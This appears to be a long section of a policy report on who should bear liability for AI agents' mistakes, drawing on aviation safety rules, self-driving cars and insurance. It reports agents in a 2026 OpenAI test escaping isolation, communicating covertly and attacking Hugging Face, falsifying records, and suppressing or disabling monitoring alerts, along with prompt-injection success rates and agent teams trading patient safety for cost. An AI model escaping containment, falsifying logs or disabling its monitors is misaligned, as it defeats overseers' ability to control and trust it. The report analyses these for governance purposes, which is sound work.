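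| Longest flight to an airport | First allowed | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours that now trigger a review | Chance of losing the second engine on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1985 | More than 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | More than 0.03 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 207 minutes (North Pacific) | 2000 | More than 0.03 | 1 in 9,700 |
| 240 minutes | 2007 | More than 0.02 | 1 in 12,500 |

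The last column gives a rough chance of failure for an engine that fails exactly as often as the limit allows. At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the chance of a failure in two hours is 0.05 × 2 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. If the limit had stayed at 0.05 for 180-minute flights, the chance would be about 1 in 6,700. The stricter limits roughly cancel out the longer exposure, so the aircraft may go further without much more danger.

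The calculation assumes that the two engines fail independently. That assumption would be false if a mechanic made the same mistake on both, so the rules forbid one person from servicing both during the same visit without supervision and extra tests. An AI deployer that uses a second copy of the same model to check its agent has a similar problem, since both copies may misread the same complaint.

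An airline's size also affects how much its record can prove. Twenty twin-engine aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year accumulate 160,000 engine hours. The ninth shutdown in a year would trigger a review under the 120-minute limit, and the fourth would under the 240-minute limit. An airline with two such aircraft would exceed every limit after a single shutdown, which could easily be bad luck. A small shop's record with its AI agent would be similarly hard to interpret.

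ETOPS gave airlines a commercial reason to monitor their engines, because a good record allowed them to fly shorter routes. Liability does not reward monitoring in this way. A regulator could do so by widening an agent's permissions in stages and requiring better monitoring at each stage.

Some of the precautions also proved useful to aircraft that had never needed special permission. The FAA found that 33 of 73 losses of cabin pressure on one manufacturer's aircraft between 1980 and 2000 happened on models with more than two engines. The agency now applies many of the extended-flight rules to passenger aircraft with three or four engines when they fly more than 180 minutes from an airport.

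### Evidence from accidents

The evidence that safety management systems prevent accidents is thin. FAA economists estimated that the 2024 extension would cost $47.4 million a year but gave no figure for its benefits. The agency reviewed accidents from 2015 to 2019 and judged that a safety management system could have prevented or lessened 35 of the 215 involving charter and commuter operators and 4 of the 33 involving air tours. Those judgements were made with hindsight, and once investigators have explained a fault, it is easy to imagine a procedure that would have caught it. One company in the FAA's voluntary programme reported that its managers now acted on high-risk problems within hours, but the FAA itself calls such evidence "anecdotal".

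A 2012 review by Matthew Thomas for Australia's transport accident investigators found few studies that measured accidents or other objective results, and no agreement on which parts of a safety management system helped most. Fatal accidents at American airlines were already too rare before 2015 for a simple comparison to detect an improvement.

The evidence is better on what happens when liability moves away from a manufacturer. In 1994 Congress ended makers' liability for most accidents in small aircraft more than 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, 2012) compares aircraft on either side of that age limit. The end of liability was associated with a fall of about 14% in the probability of an accident. Owners and pilots seem to have become more careful once they could no longer expect compensation from the maker. They filed more flight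 plans and wore seat belts more often. They also made fewer night flights and retired some old aircraft.

These owners took more care and flew less, so the study supports both responses one might expect from a named AI deployer. It also fits De Chiara and colleagues' model, in which experts check an AI's advice less when its developer pays for the harm. But pilots have a reason to be careful that a retailer's managers lack, because careless flying may kill them and a bad refund puts no manager in danger. The aircraft were also at least 18 years old, so ending their makers' liability could do little to worsen designs finished long before. An AI developer is still changing its model and might spend less on safety if nobody could sue it.

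### When the airline and its regulator both fail

The Alaska Airlines crash began with a worn screw that moved part of the tail. In the mid-1980s the airline had greased it about every 500 flight hours. By 1996 it had extended the interval to eight months, or roughly 2,550 hours. Investigators blamed the crash on poor lubrication and said the longer interval, and the FAA's approval of it, had contributed. As in ETOPS, the airline had received more freedom, but without adequate evidence that the part could safely go that long between greasings.

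A case at Southwest Airlines exposed a weakness in protected reporting. In March 2007 the airline told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 Boeing 737s, which had by then made almost 60,000 flights. It kept flying them for about another week, and six turned out to have cracks. An FAA supervisor accepted the report as a voluntary disclosure, which would normally have spared the airline a penalty. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million. The Department of Transportation's inspector general, who audits the FAA, found that the local office had become too close to the airline.

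Since 2011 the eCFR certification rules have barred airlines from using a former FAA inspector who oversaw them as their representative to the agency for two years after the inspector leaves it. Oversight still had gaps. In 2020 the inspector general reported that Southwest had made more than 150,000 flights with second-hand aircraft that did not meet American standards. Southwest had a safety management system, but FAA inspectors were not evaluating how well the airline assessed its own risks. A regulator of AI agents could make the same mistake by checking that a deployer had a monitoring procedure without reading any of the conversations the procedure was supposed to cover.

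### Who pays after an air crash?

Victims of an airline accident can claim from companies other than the certificated airline. On most international flights, the Montreal Convention requires the airline to pay up to roughly $200,000 for a passenger's death or injury in an accident, without proof of fault. The airline is also liable for losses above that unless it proves that it was not negligent or that someone else was entirely to blame. It may seek to recover what it pays from others who are responsible, and passengers' families can also sue the manufacturer.

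The 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019 killed 346 people. On both flights, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual and told airlines about it only after the Indonesian crash, so the first airline could not have trained its crews to recognise it. Families sued Boeing, which in 2021 accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash. Making only the airlines liable would have protected the company that made the most important mistake. An AI deployer may likewise be unable to monitor for behaviour that its developer has not disclosed.

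### Drones without a pilot watching

American rules for small commercial drones currently require a licensed pilot, who must normally keep the drone in sight. On 7 August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. It would make the organisation responsible for its flights and drop the requirement for a licensed pilot. The organisation would name an operations supervisor, and flight coordinators would watch over largely automated drones. A permit would cover smaller operations, such as a delivery fleet of up to 100 drones, while larger or riskier operations would need a certificate and a safety management system.

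The change makes sense when one person supervises many drones without steering any of them. Fining that person for each drone's mistake would repeat what happened to Uber's safety driver. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, expects the rule to make routine deliveries, inspections and emergency work possible if the FAA gets the safety arrangements right.

Companies cannot use the new system yet. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported that the final rule had been under White House review since 10 July 2026, and that pilots of conventional aircraft that don't broadcast their position were being asked to accept sometimes having to give way to drones. On 8 December, Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported that the legal deadline had passed and the review was continuing.

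### What depends on aviation's slow pace

An aircraft engine stays in service for decades with few major changes, so last year's shutdown rate is a good guide to this year's. But a developer may replace the model behind an AI agent several times a year. The agent does produce evidence faster than an engine, and if it makes 10,000 decisions a day, it will reveal a common mistake within hours. Rare and serious mistakes take much longer to rule out. To be 95% confident that an agent leaks bank details in fewer than 1 in 100,000 cases, a retailer would need about 300,000 cases without a leak. The agent could handle that many in a month, but someone or something would have to check every case reliably. If the retailer checked fifty conversations a week, it would need more than a century.

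Airlines also agree on what to count. An engine shutdown is the same event everywhere, but whether an agent wrongly refused a refund depends on the shop's returns policy and sometimes on whose account of the facts one believes. A regulator could set common definitions for some events, such as a payment above the permitted limit or a disclosure of one customer's details to another, but defining bad advice or unfair treatment would be much harder.

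Inspection would be the most expensive part to copy. The FAA assigns an office to each airline, and the United States has fewer than a hundred large ones. Hundreds of thousands of shops might use AI agents, and no regulator could visit them all. A two-part approval like the one in ETOPS would reduce the work somewhat, because an authority could examine a widely used model once and then check only what each deployer had connected to it. It could inspect banks and large retailers regularly, and small shops at random or after complaints. The model's developer would also have to report every significant update.

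## Can a deployer see and stop what its agents do?

A company that has to pay for its AI agents' mistakes will monitor them more closely only if it can. A retailer that runs a refund agent on another company's model has some of the information and control it needs. The model's developer has most of the rest.

### Who knows what, and who can act

The retailer can record every tool call, such as an order search or a payment, but it cannot look inside the model. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), a law review article that applies the law and economics of human agents to AI, notes that developers can read an agent's "internal monologue", the reasoning it writes out before acting. That text may not match how the agent reached its decision.

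| | Retailer | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Sees instructions and tool calls | Yes | Only what passes through the model |
| Knows whether a refund was correct | Yes, if somebody checks | Rarely |
| Sees the model's written reasoning | Sometimes, or only a summary | Yes |
| Knows the training data and the model's internal activity | No | Yes |
| Knows of the same failure at other shops | No | Only if it looks, or the shops report it |
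| Can retrain the model | No | Yes |
| Can restrict the agent's tools and spending | Yes | No, but it can make the model refuse some requests |
| Can stop the agent | Yes, by cutting off its access | Yes, by closing the retailer's account |

Failures at other shops can reveal a fault that a single shop would miss. Suppose an update makes the agent send one refund in 5,000 to the wrong customer. A shop that pays 500 refunds a month would see this about once in ten months and probably think it was a one-off. Across 1,000 such shops, it would happen about 100 times a month. But the developer will notice the pattern only if the shops report the errors, because the wrong payments appear in the shops' accounts and not in the model.

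*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division in a real product, HubSpot's Breeze. Businesses build agents by filling in templates, and the agents can then run automatically when data changes. Neither HubSpot nor the business fully controls or sees what the other contributes. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, and the business cannot inspect the underlying OpenAI model.

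The retailer can stop its own agent without asking anyone, but if the agent has handed work to other agents, the retailer may have to stop those too.

### Kolt's doubts about monitoring

Kolt argues that the usual ways of controlling human agents work badly on AI agents. Penalties don't deter software, and an AI agent designed to seek its own financial gain would have a conflict of interest with its owner. Incentives also target disloyalty, a common cause of harm by human agents, whereas AI agents often do harm because they are not competent, as when a customer service agent gets a company's policy wrong in an unfamiliar situation.

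Monitoring is expensive when agents work faster than people and in large numbers. Some of their work, such as business decisions for an online shop, is also hard to judge, and their mistakes can be hard to predict. Kolt quotes three other law professors on the "basic tautological challenge" of asking humans to monitor systems designed to outperform them. If more AI does the monitoring, it may share the agents' faults, and people may trust the combination too much. Even perfect monitoring only identifies problems, and somebody still has to act on them.

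For common mistakes, the argument from speed is weaker than it looks, because a small random sample can reveal them. If 4% of the refund agent's decisions are wrong, a clerk who reads fifty random conversations a week has an 87% chance of finding at least one mistake, whether the agent handled 1,000 cases that week or 100,000. But the busier agent makes 100 times as many mistakes before the clerk finds one. Sampling is also unlikely to catch rare, serious failures such as a leak of bank details, and for these Kolt's doubts seem justified.

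The argument from incompetence may even support holding the deployer liable, because the retailer, not the agent, needs a reason to correct the mistakes.

### Identifiers, logs and incident reports

Kolt argues for more visibility into what agents do. He points to a 2024 proposal by Alan Chan and co-authors for real-time monitoring, logs, and identifiers that indicate an AI agent is involved in an activity. Real-time monitoring could stop a run of wrong payments partway through.

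Staufer and colleagues checked what developers disclosed about 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. Only seven had stable, published technical details that a website could use to recognise them, and six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. For 21, the researchers found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically, which let websites verify where they came from. The signature identifies the product rather than the business or person using it, so a victim could not use it to identify the deployer.

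Logs were more common, but their detail varied. Ten agents provided detailed records of their actions with visible reasoning, and six showed only a summary of the reasoning. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. For many of the agents sold to businesses, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether a customer could monitor individual runs.

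Twenty of the 30 had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, but four that worked autonomously had none. On some business platforms, a customer can't stop one agent without stopping all of them. A retailer that had to shut down its stock and delivery agents to stop a faulty refund agent would probably hesitate.

These figures cover only what developers made public, and some developers may give paying customers more information. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Still, a retailer choosing an agent has to start from public information, and for 25 of the 30 agents it would have found no results from the developer's own safety tests.

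Sharing incident reports is harder than keeping logs, because the developer often holds the most useful facts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has called for independent investigations of serious misbehaviour by agents. According to The Decoder, investigators would ask which models and safeguards were involved, whether a particular training run had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned correction would address the cause. A retailer could answer almost none of these questions about its own refund agent. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

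### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

Even a company that builds and runs its own agents can have trouble monitoring them, so divided knowledge is not the whole problem. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents built on its own models to test their hacking ability. Nobody doubted whose agents they were, but they got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and how about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents began exchanging messages on 8 July and attacked on 11 July, so OpenAI had almost three days to notice and intervene.

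OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. It had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, and had not set up monitoring for the rest, although it could have. A liable retailer could make the same mistake by reviewing only refunds above £50 and missing hundreds of wrongly refused £20 claims.

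The logs were also hard to use afterwards. METR had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, and its investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A small part of the activity was missing from the data. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified some of the record on a small scale. A retailer has an advantage because its bank keeps a separate record of payments that the refund agent cannot edit.

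In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). A deployer should therefore keep its alarms and logs where its agents can't change them, which is an ordinary precaution with human staff who handle money.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to a shop. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the July tests used reduced safeguards so that staff could examine the full risk. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents, some with tasks that turned out to be impossible. A refund agent works under very different conditions, so the incident is weak evidence of how often one would misbehave. It is better evidence that expertise, full control and clear responsibility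 do not guarantee complete monitoring. Most retailers have far less expertise than OpenAI, but they also have far less to watch.

### What closer monitoring costs

After the attack, OpenAI expanded its monitoring. Simple detectors now check the model's internal activity continuously and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors, though the figure varies widely with the type of work.

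For a retailer that spends £200 a month on its model, 20% would be £40, much less than the wages of someone who reads conversations. But the retailer couldn't set up the same system itself. The first stage reads activity inside the model, which only the company running the model can see, so the developer would have to provide the system as a service. The estimate also covers only computing, and somebody has to be on duty to answer the alerts.

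Evidence on how much such systems miss is limited. In July OpenAI took a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved during internal use and replayed them with a new monitor that could pause the session and alert the user. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging, but the test used only misbehaviour OpenAI had already found.

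Deciding to stop an agent can take much longer than stopping it. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its system detects something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Research jobs stop producing output within 35 seconds of the order to stop, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the controls that OpenAI described on 18 November. If the alert and the review took the full hour, a refund agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day would make about 400 in that time.

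Automatic stops avoid this delay. 日本時事新聞 adds that OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A retailer could set a similar rule for payments, such as stopping an agent when refunds in any ten minutes exceed five times the usual amount. The rule would occasionally stop an agent that is working properly, such as after a product recall, but that seems acceptable. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's own account of the November controls, also has a section on responding to incidents and disclosing them, which is the part most relevant to California.

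### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that the company failed to monitor its experiments adequately, ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices. It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

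Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and accuses OpenAI of making agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

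The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance law, not on any statute about AI agents. Each of the two defendants could be fined up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the fines would total up to $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted every person whom OpenAI had misled. Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices, and he is seeking a court order to change them. As with Cruise's permit, the order could matter more than the fine.

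OpenAI announced most of its new monitoring in August, before Bonta announced his investigation, so the lawsuit should not get credit for it. Fear of such a suit may have contributed, along with embarrassment and concern about the next model.

The case could also discourage candour. METR's investigators wrote that they knew their report might lead AI developers not to invite outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Arlen and Kraakman worry similarly that a company which looks for wrongs creates evidence against itself. California's complaint partly avoids this problem because it covers poor monitoring and poor disclosure as well as the incidents.

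### Naming a safety lead in a team of agents

A retailer may split the refund job among several agents, so that one reads the complaint, another checks the policy and a third pays. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such teams behave as safely as a single agent built on the same model.

In one task, agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. In the exercise, patients died if the software missed their sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. The agents were supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, so they had to choose between safety and savings. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, brought the average to $1,445.

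A team of one manager and eight programmers chose savings more often than a lone agent did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the lone agent's did. With the two weakest models, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. A retailer could not predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent or from tests on a different task.

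Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole system and less likely to fix harm when they found it, often because it was outside their own assignment. Differences in testing, discovering harm and fixing it statistically accounted for 84% of single agents' advantage over teams. This explanation worked less well in the recommender task.

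Putting one agent in charge of safety, with the power to change any file, usually helped in the sepsis task. Combining this safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager worked most reliably. Several alternatives did not close the gap, including having agents review each other's work, telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety, and requiring agents to report concerns to the manager.

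This is weak evidence for naming one deployer in law, even though one responsible party did better than eight. The safety lead was software following an instruction, and it faced no financial loss or lawsuit. It could also change every part of the team's work, while a named retailer cannot change the model. The experiments used simulated tasks and only Anthropic's models. They are more useful to a retailer deciding how to organise its agents, and perhaps its staff, because they suggest that whoever is responsible for safety also needs the power to correct what others have done.

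### Should the developer be liable instead?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, wants the law to focus on developers. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of a model bill, argues that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when the evidence is inside a few companies' laboratories. Like the Joint Committee on Human Rights, it also complains that developers push liability onto smaller businesses.

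The bill would make developers of the largest models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, meaning at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. If several developers contributed to the harm, they would be jointly liable and divide the damages according to how much each had caused. The bill would exempt deployers and cancel contracts that force others to cover a developer's losses.

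The opposing argument is that the deployer knows the setting. A developer cannot tell whether an agent should have access to a power station's controls or only to its maintenance records, but the electricity company can. Under the bill, an electricity company that gave an agent far too much access would not be strictly liable for a resulting blackout. A victim could still sue the company for negligence, because the bill leaves other claims in place, but would have to prove carelessness.

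The two approaches conflict less than they appear to. The refund agent will almost never cause a catastrophe as the bill defines it, so a named deployer could be responsible for ordinary harm and the developer for disasters. The harder cases fall between these, such as when a fault in one model costs customers of thousands of shops a few pounds each.

Kolt would allocate liability according to each company's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to pay for it. He warns against simply expecting more care from makers of specialised agents, because rich developers might then leave that market to poorer companies with less safe products. OpenAI wants governments to require developers, model hosts, deployers and users to secure the systems they each control. It is reasonable to make each party responsible for what it controls, although OpenAI has an obvious interest in sharing the burden.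 A victim would still have to find out who controlled what.

A middle position would let the victim claim from the named deployer, give each company duties that match its powers, and leave the companies to settle the rest through recourse claims against each other. The developer would have to provide usable logs, announce updates and warn its customers about known faults. The retailer would have to check a sample of decisions and stop the agent when something went wrong.

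Suppose an update makes the retailer's agent refuse valid claims worth £1,000 a day. The developer learns of the fault from another shop after five days but warns nobody. The retailer would have found it after ten days if it had sampled conversations, but it reads none, and the fault lasts thirty days. The retailer owes its customers £30,000. It bears the first £5,000 itself, because neither company knew of the fault yet, and recovers the next £5,000 from the developer.

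Who bears the last £20,000 depends on the rule for recourse. If the companies split it, the retailer bears £15,000 in total, and sampling would have saved it £10,000. If a retailer that failed to monitor recovers nothing for those twenty days, it bears £25,000, and sampling would have saved it the full £20,000. The second rule gives the retailer a stronger reason to monitor, but the developer then pays only £5,000 despite giving no warning all month. A regulator could fine the developer separately for that. Either rule requires the developer to keep a record of when it learned of the fault, which the retailer cannot reconstruct.

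## Does liability narrow what agents are allowed to do?

A deployer that has to pay for its agent's mistakes may give the agent less to do. The simple model of scope and monitoring predicts this when monitoring catches few mistakes. Carmakers faced a similar choice earlier. Some accept responsibility for how their cars perform when driving themselves, while others leave it with the driver.

### Mercedes and Tesla

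Mercedes-Benz launched Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 and in the United States in late 2023. It is a "Level 3" system, which means the car drives itself in certain conditions and the person at the wheel may look away until the car signals them to take over. Mercedes said it would accept responsibility for crashes the system caused. In the United States, Drive Pilot worked only up to 40 mph and only in California and Nevada, WardsAuto reports. It could not engage in rain or at night, according to Particle.news' *Mercedes Pauses Drive Pilot Level 3, Drops ‘Eyes‑Off’ From Upcoming S‑Class Refresh*.

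Mercedes loosened some of these limits while it remained responsible. In Germany, the system's top speed rose from 60 km/h at launch to 95 km/h. In June 2025, Mercedes-Benz USA (2025) announced a software update that made the system available in more situations, including some construction zones. But in January 2026, Dnistran reported in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that Mercedes had "temporarily scrapped" the system. The new S-Class instead has a driver-assistance system that can handle city traffic across the United States, but the driver must keep watching the road and remains responsible.

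Mercedes gave reasons other than liability for pausing Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, although the pause looks like the predicted effect of liability. It told WardsAuto that certifying the system state by state was complicated and that customers got too little from it. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* also mentions mounting costs and changes among suppliers. BMW is dropping its own Level 3 system from the 7 Series. S&P Global (2026) reports that BMW's head of research said in March that demand was too weak to make the technology profitable. It puts the price of such systems in Germany at €6,000 to €7,000.

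Regulation and engineering also explain much of why these systems are so narrowly limited. United Nations rules capped them at 60 km/h until 2023. A car whose driver may look away also needs duplicate steering, brakes and power, no matter who pays for crashes. Expected damages presumably add to the cost, but nobody has published a figure that separates them from the rest. Mercedes is still working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph, which it would be unlikely to do if liability were the main obstacle.

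Tesla kept the driver responsible for Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and let people use it on far more roads. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

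In August 2025 a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), one of the main arguments against Tesla was that it had failed to restrict Autopilot to the roads it was meant for. Another was that the car did too little to check that drivers were paying attention. The plaintiffs were in effect asking for a narrower operational design domain as well as closer monitoring.

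Tesla was one-third at fault for the crash, and its share of the victims' compensation was $42.6 million, which implies total losses of about $129 million. Another $200 million in punitive damages brings the amount Tesla owes to nearly twice those losses. Tesla says a pre-trial agreement reduces the amount to $172 million, which the plaintiffs dispute (Michigan Public, 2025). A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla's appeal is pending. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief urging the appeals court to throw out the verdict.

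The verdict gives a carmaker a strong reason to restrict where its system works only if the company expects more such verdicts. Marquette Law School notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers themselves. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing. The verdict also came more than six years after the crash, and Tesla sold many cars in the meantime.

### Waymo's expansion

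Waymo has expanded quickly even though its cars have no driver to share the blame. Its paid rides doubled from 250,000 a week in April 2025 to 500,000 in March 2026 (InsideEVs, *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*). In September it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October, Lambert (2026) reported that the company would extend its service in five areas within a week (*Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

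Permits and local rules affected where Waymo's cars could go. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Waymo expands more slowly where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis. In California, the Public Utilities Commission approved a larger territory in August 2026, and the area that Waymo reports on grew from five counties to 18, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The approval did not change Waymo's responsibility for its cars.

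The DMV also imposed the freeway ban of November 2026 through the permit. Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. It kept its rides on ordinary streets and continued testing on freeways with trained staff at the wheel, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Potter writes that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to roadworks and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban. The ban narrows the system's job fairly precisely, since it removes the one kind of road where the fault is dangerous and states what Waymo must show to regain access.

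Hubbard's figures give some idea of how much supervision wider service requires. Waymo's remote staff helped its Californian cars about 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026. The cars drove 18% further in the third quarter, so the total number of times staff helped them rose by about the same proportion, while reported collisions fell from 291 to 201.

Waymo is good evidence that a company that bears full responsibility for its system can expand what the system does when the technology works and the market is large. But Waymo may not be typical, since it survived and has a very rich parent company. Cruise had much the same responsibility, and GM closed Cruise's robotaxi business.

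### Limits on AI agents

Companies have limited what AI agents can do from the start. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it trained the agent to ask before making a purchase and to refuse bank transfers, and it required users to watch while the agent sent emails. Anthropic blocked financial websites when it began testing a browser agent, Claude for Chrome, that August. In September 2025, the payments company Stripe introduced a token that lets an agent pay one seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time.

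Fear of lawsuits may have played a part, but there was also a technical reason, since agents sometimes obey instructions hidden in web pages and emails. In Anthropic's tests before the launch, such attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new protections and 11.2% with them. Even a company that nobody could sue would have good reason to keep such an agent away from bank accounts.

Surveys of business customers also leave it unclear whether liability narrows what agents are allowed to do. Gartner, a research company, surveyed 360 IT managers in mid-2025 and found that only 15% were considering, testing or using fully autonomous agents. About three-quarters thought agents gave attackers a new way in. A data breach also brings claims and fines, so worries about security are hard to separate from worries about liability.

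The most dependable limits are outside the model. A customer with a clever complaint may persuade the agent to ignore the retailer's instruction to "never refund more than £100", but if the payment system rejects anything above £100, the refund fails whatever the agent decides. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, points out that today's agents cannot own assets or receive payments, so a person or company always holds the account or the keys. Xu sees this as a constraint and proposes giving agents their own digital wallets to remove it. For a named deployer, though, the account is the best place to set a spending limit and the quickest place to stop a faulty agent.

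### When only the responsibility shrinks

A company can also reduce its own responsibility without changing the work the agent does. Its terms of use may tell customers to check everything the agent produces, or it may add a button that a person must click before each action. Whether the button reduces risk depends on what the person can see and how much time they have.

Someone who asks an agent to buy a kettle can sensibly approve the purchase, because they know what they wanted and can see the price and the seller on the screen. But the screen doesn't show whether the agent has also passed the buyer's card details to someone else. A clerk who has to approve 10,000 refunds in an eight-hour day has less than three seconds for each. The retailer would need about seven clerks to give each refund twenty seconds.

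A retailer could plant mistakes to test how well its approval button works. Suppose it slips 20 refunds it knows are wrong into the clerk's queue, and the clerk approves 18 of them. The button then stops only about 10% of bad refunds, so it is a weak safeguard. A regulator or an insurer could ask for the result of this test, which would be more informative than a statement that a human approves every payment.

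Naming the deployer as responsible in law helps if the deployer cannot disclaim that responsibility in its terms of service. A retailer that remained responsible after a customer clicked to approve an agent's action would want to know whether these approvals caught any mistakes.

### Insurance

Insurance can widen or narrow what an agent is allowed to do. A retailer with cover can survive a rare disaster, so it may let its agent do more. A retailer that cannot get cover, or can get it only on strict conditions, may let its agent do less.

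In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. According to the law firm Fenwick, the exclusion applies to bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury. A narrower clause, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), applies only to personal and advertising injury. The definition of generative AI includes any machine-learning system that can create text, images, audio, video or code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. It would therefore include a refund agent that writes to customers. Insurers have since moved from "discussing to implementing" such exclusions, according to *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*.

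These clauses make little difference for the refund agent, because general liability policies mainly cover injuries and damaged property and would rarely have paid for a wrongly refused refund anyway. The retailer would look to its cyber insurance or to a policy for professional mistakes. But Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports that insurers are narrowing cyber policies too, and that most have decided for now that they cannot insure AI liability. A smaller group sells this coverage, and some of these insurers require adversarial testing or a review of how the company governs its AI.

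AIUC, a start-up that Fortune (2025) profiled, combines a standard for AI agents with independent audits and insurance, and charges less for safer systems. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, was the first company to get a policy backed by the standard, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks. AgentCertified, a website about such certificates, says that a company must also document the agent's permitted actions, tools, data and decisions precisely enough for an auditor to check them. This requires the company to define what the agent may do, but not to keep that range of tasks narrow.

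The company that benefits from selling the insurance also writes the standard, so it may be tempted to certify too easily, although it would then lose money on claims. The ElevenLabs policy covers agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy, so a retailer that uses one of these agents has little extra reason to watch it unless the price or terms depend on the retailer's own monitoring.

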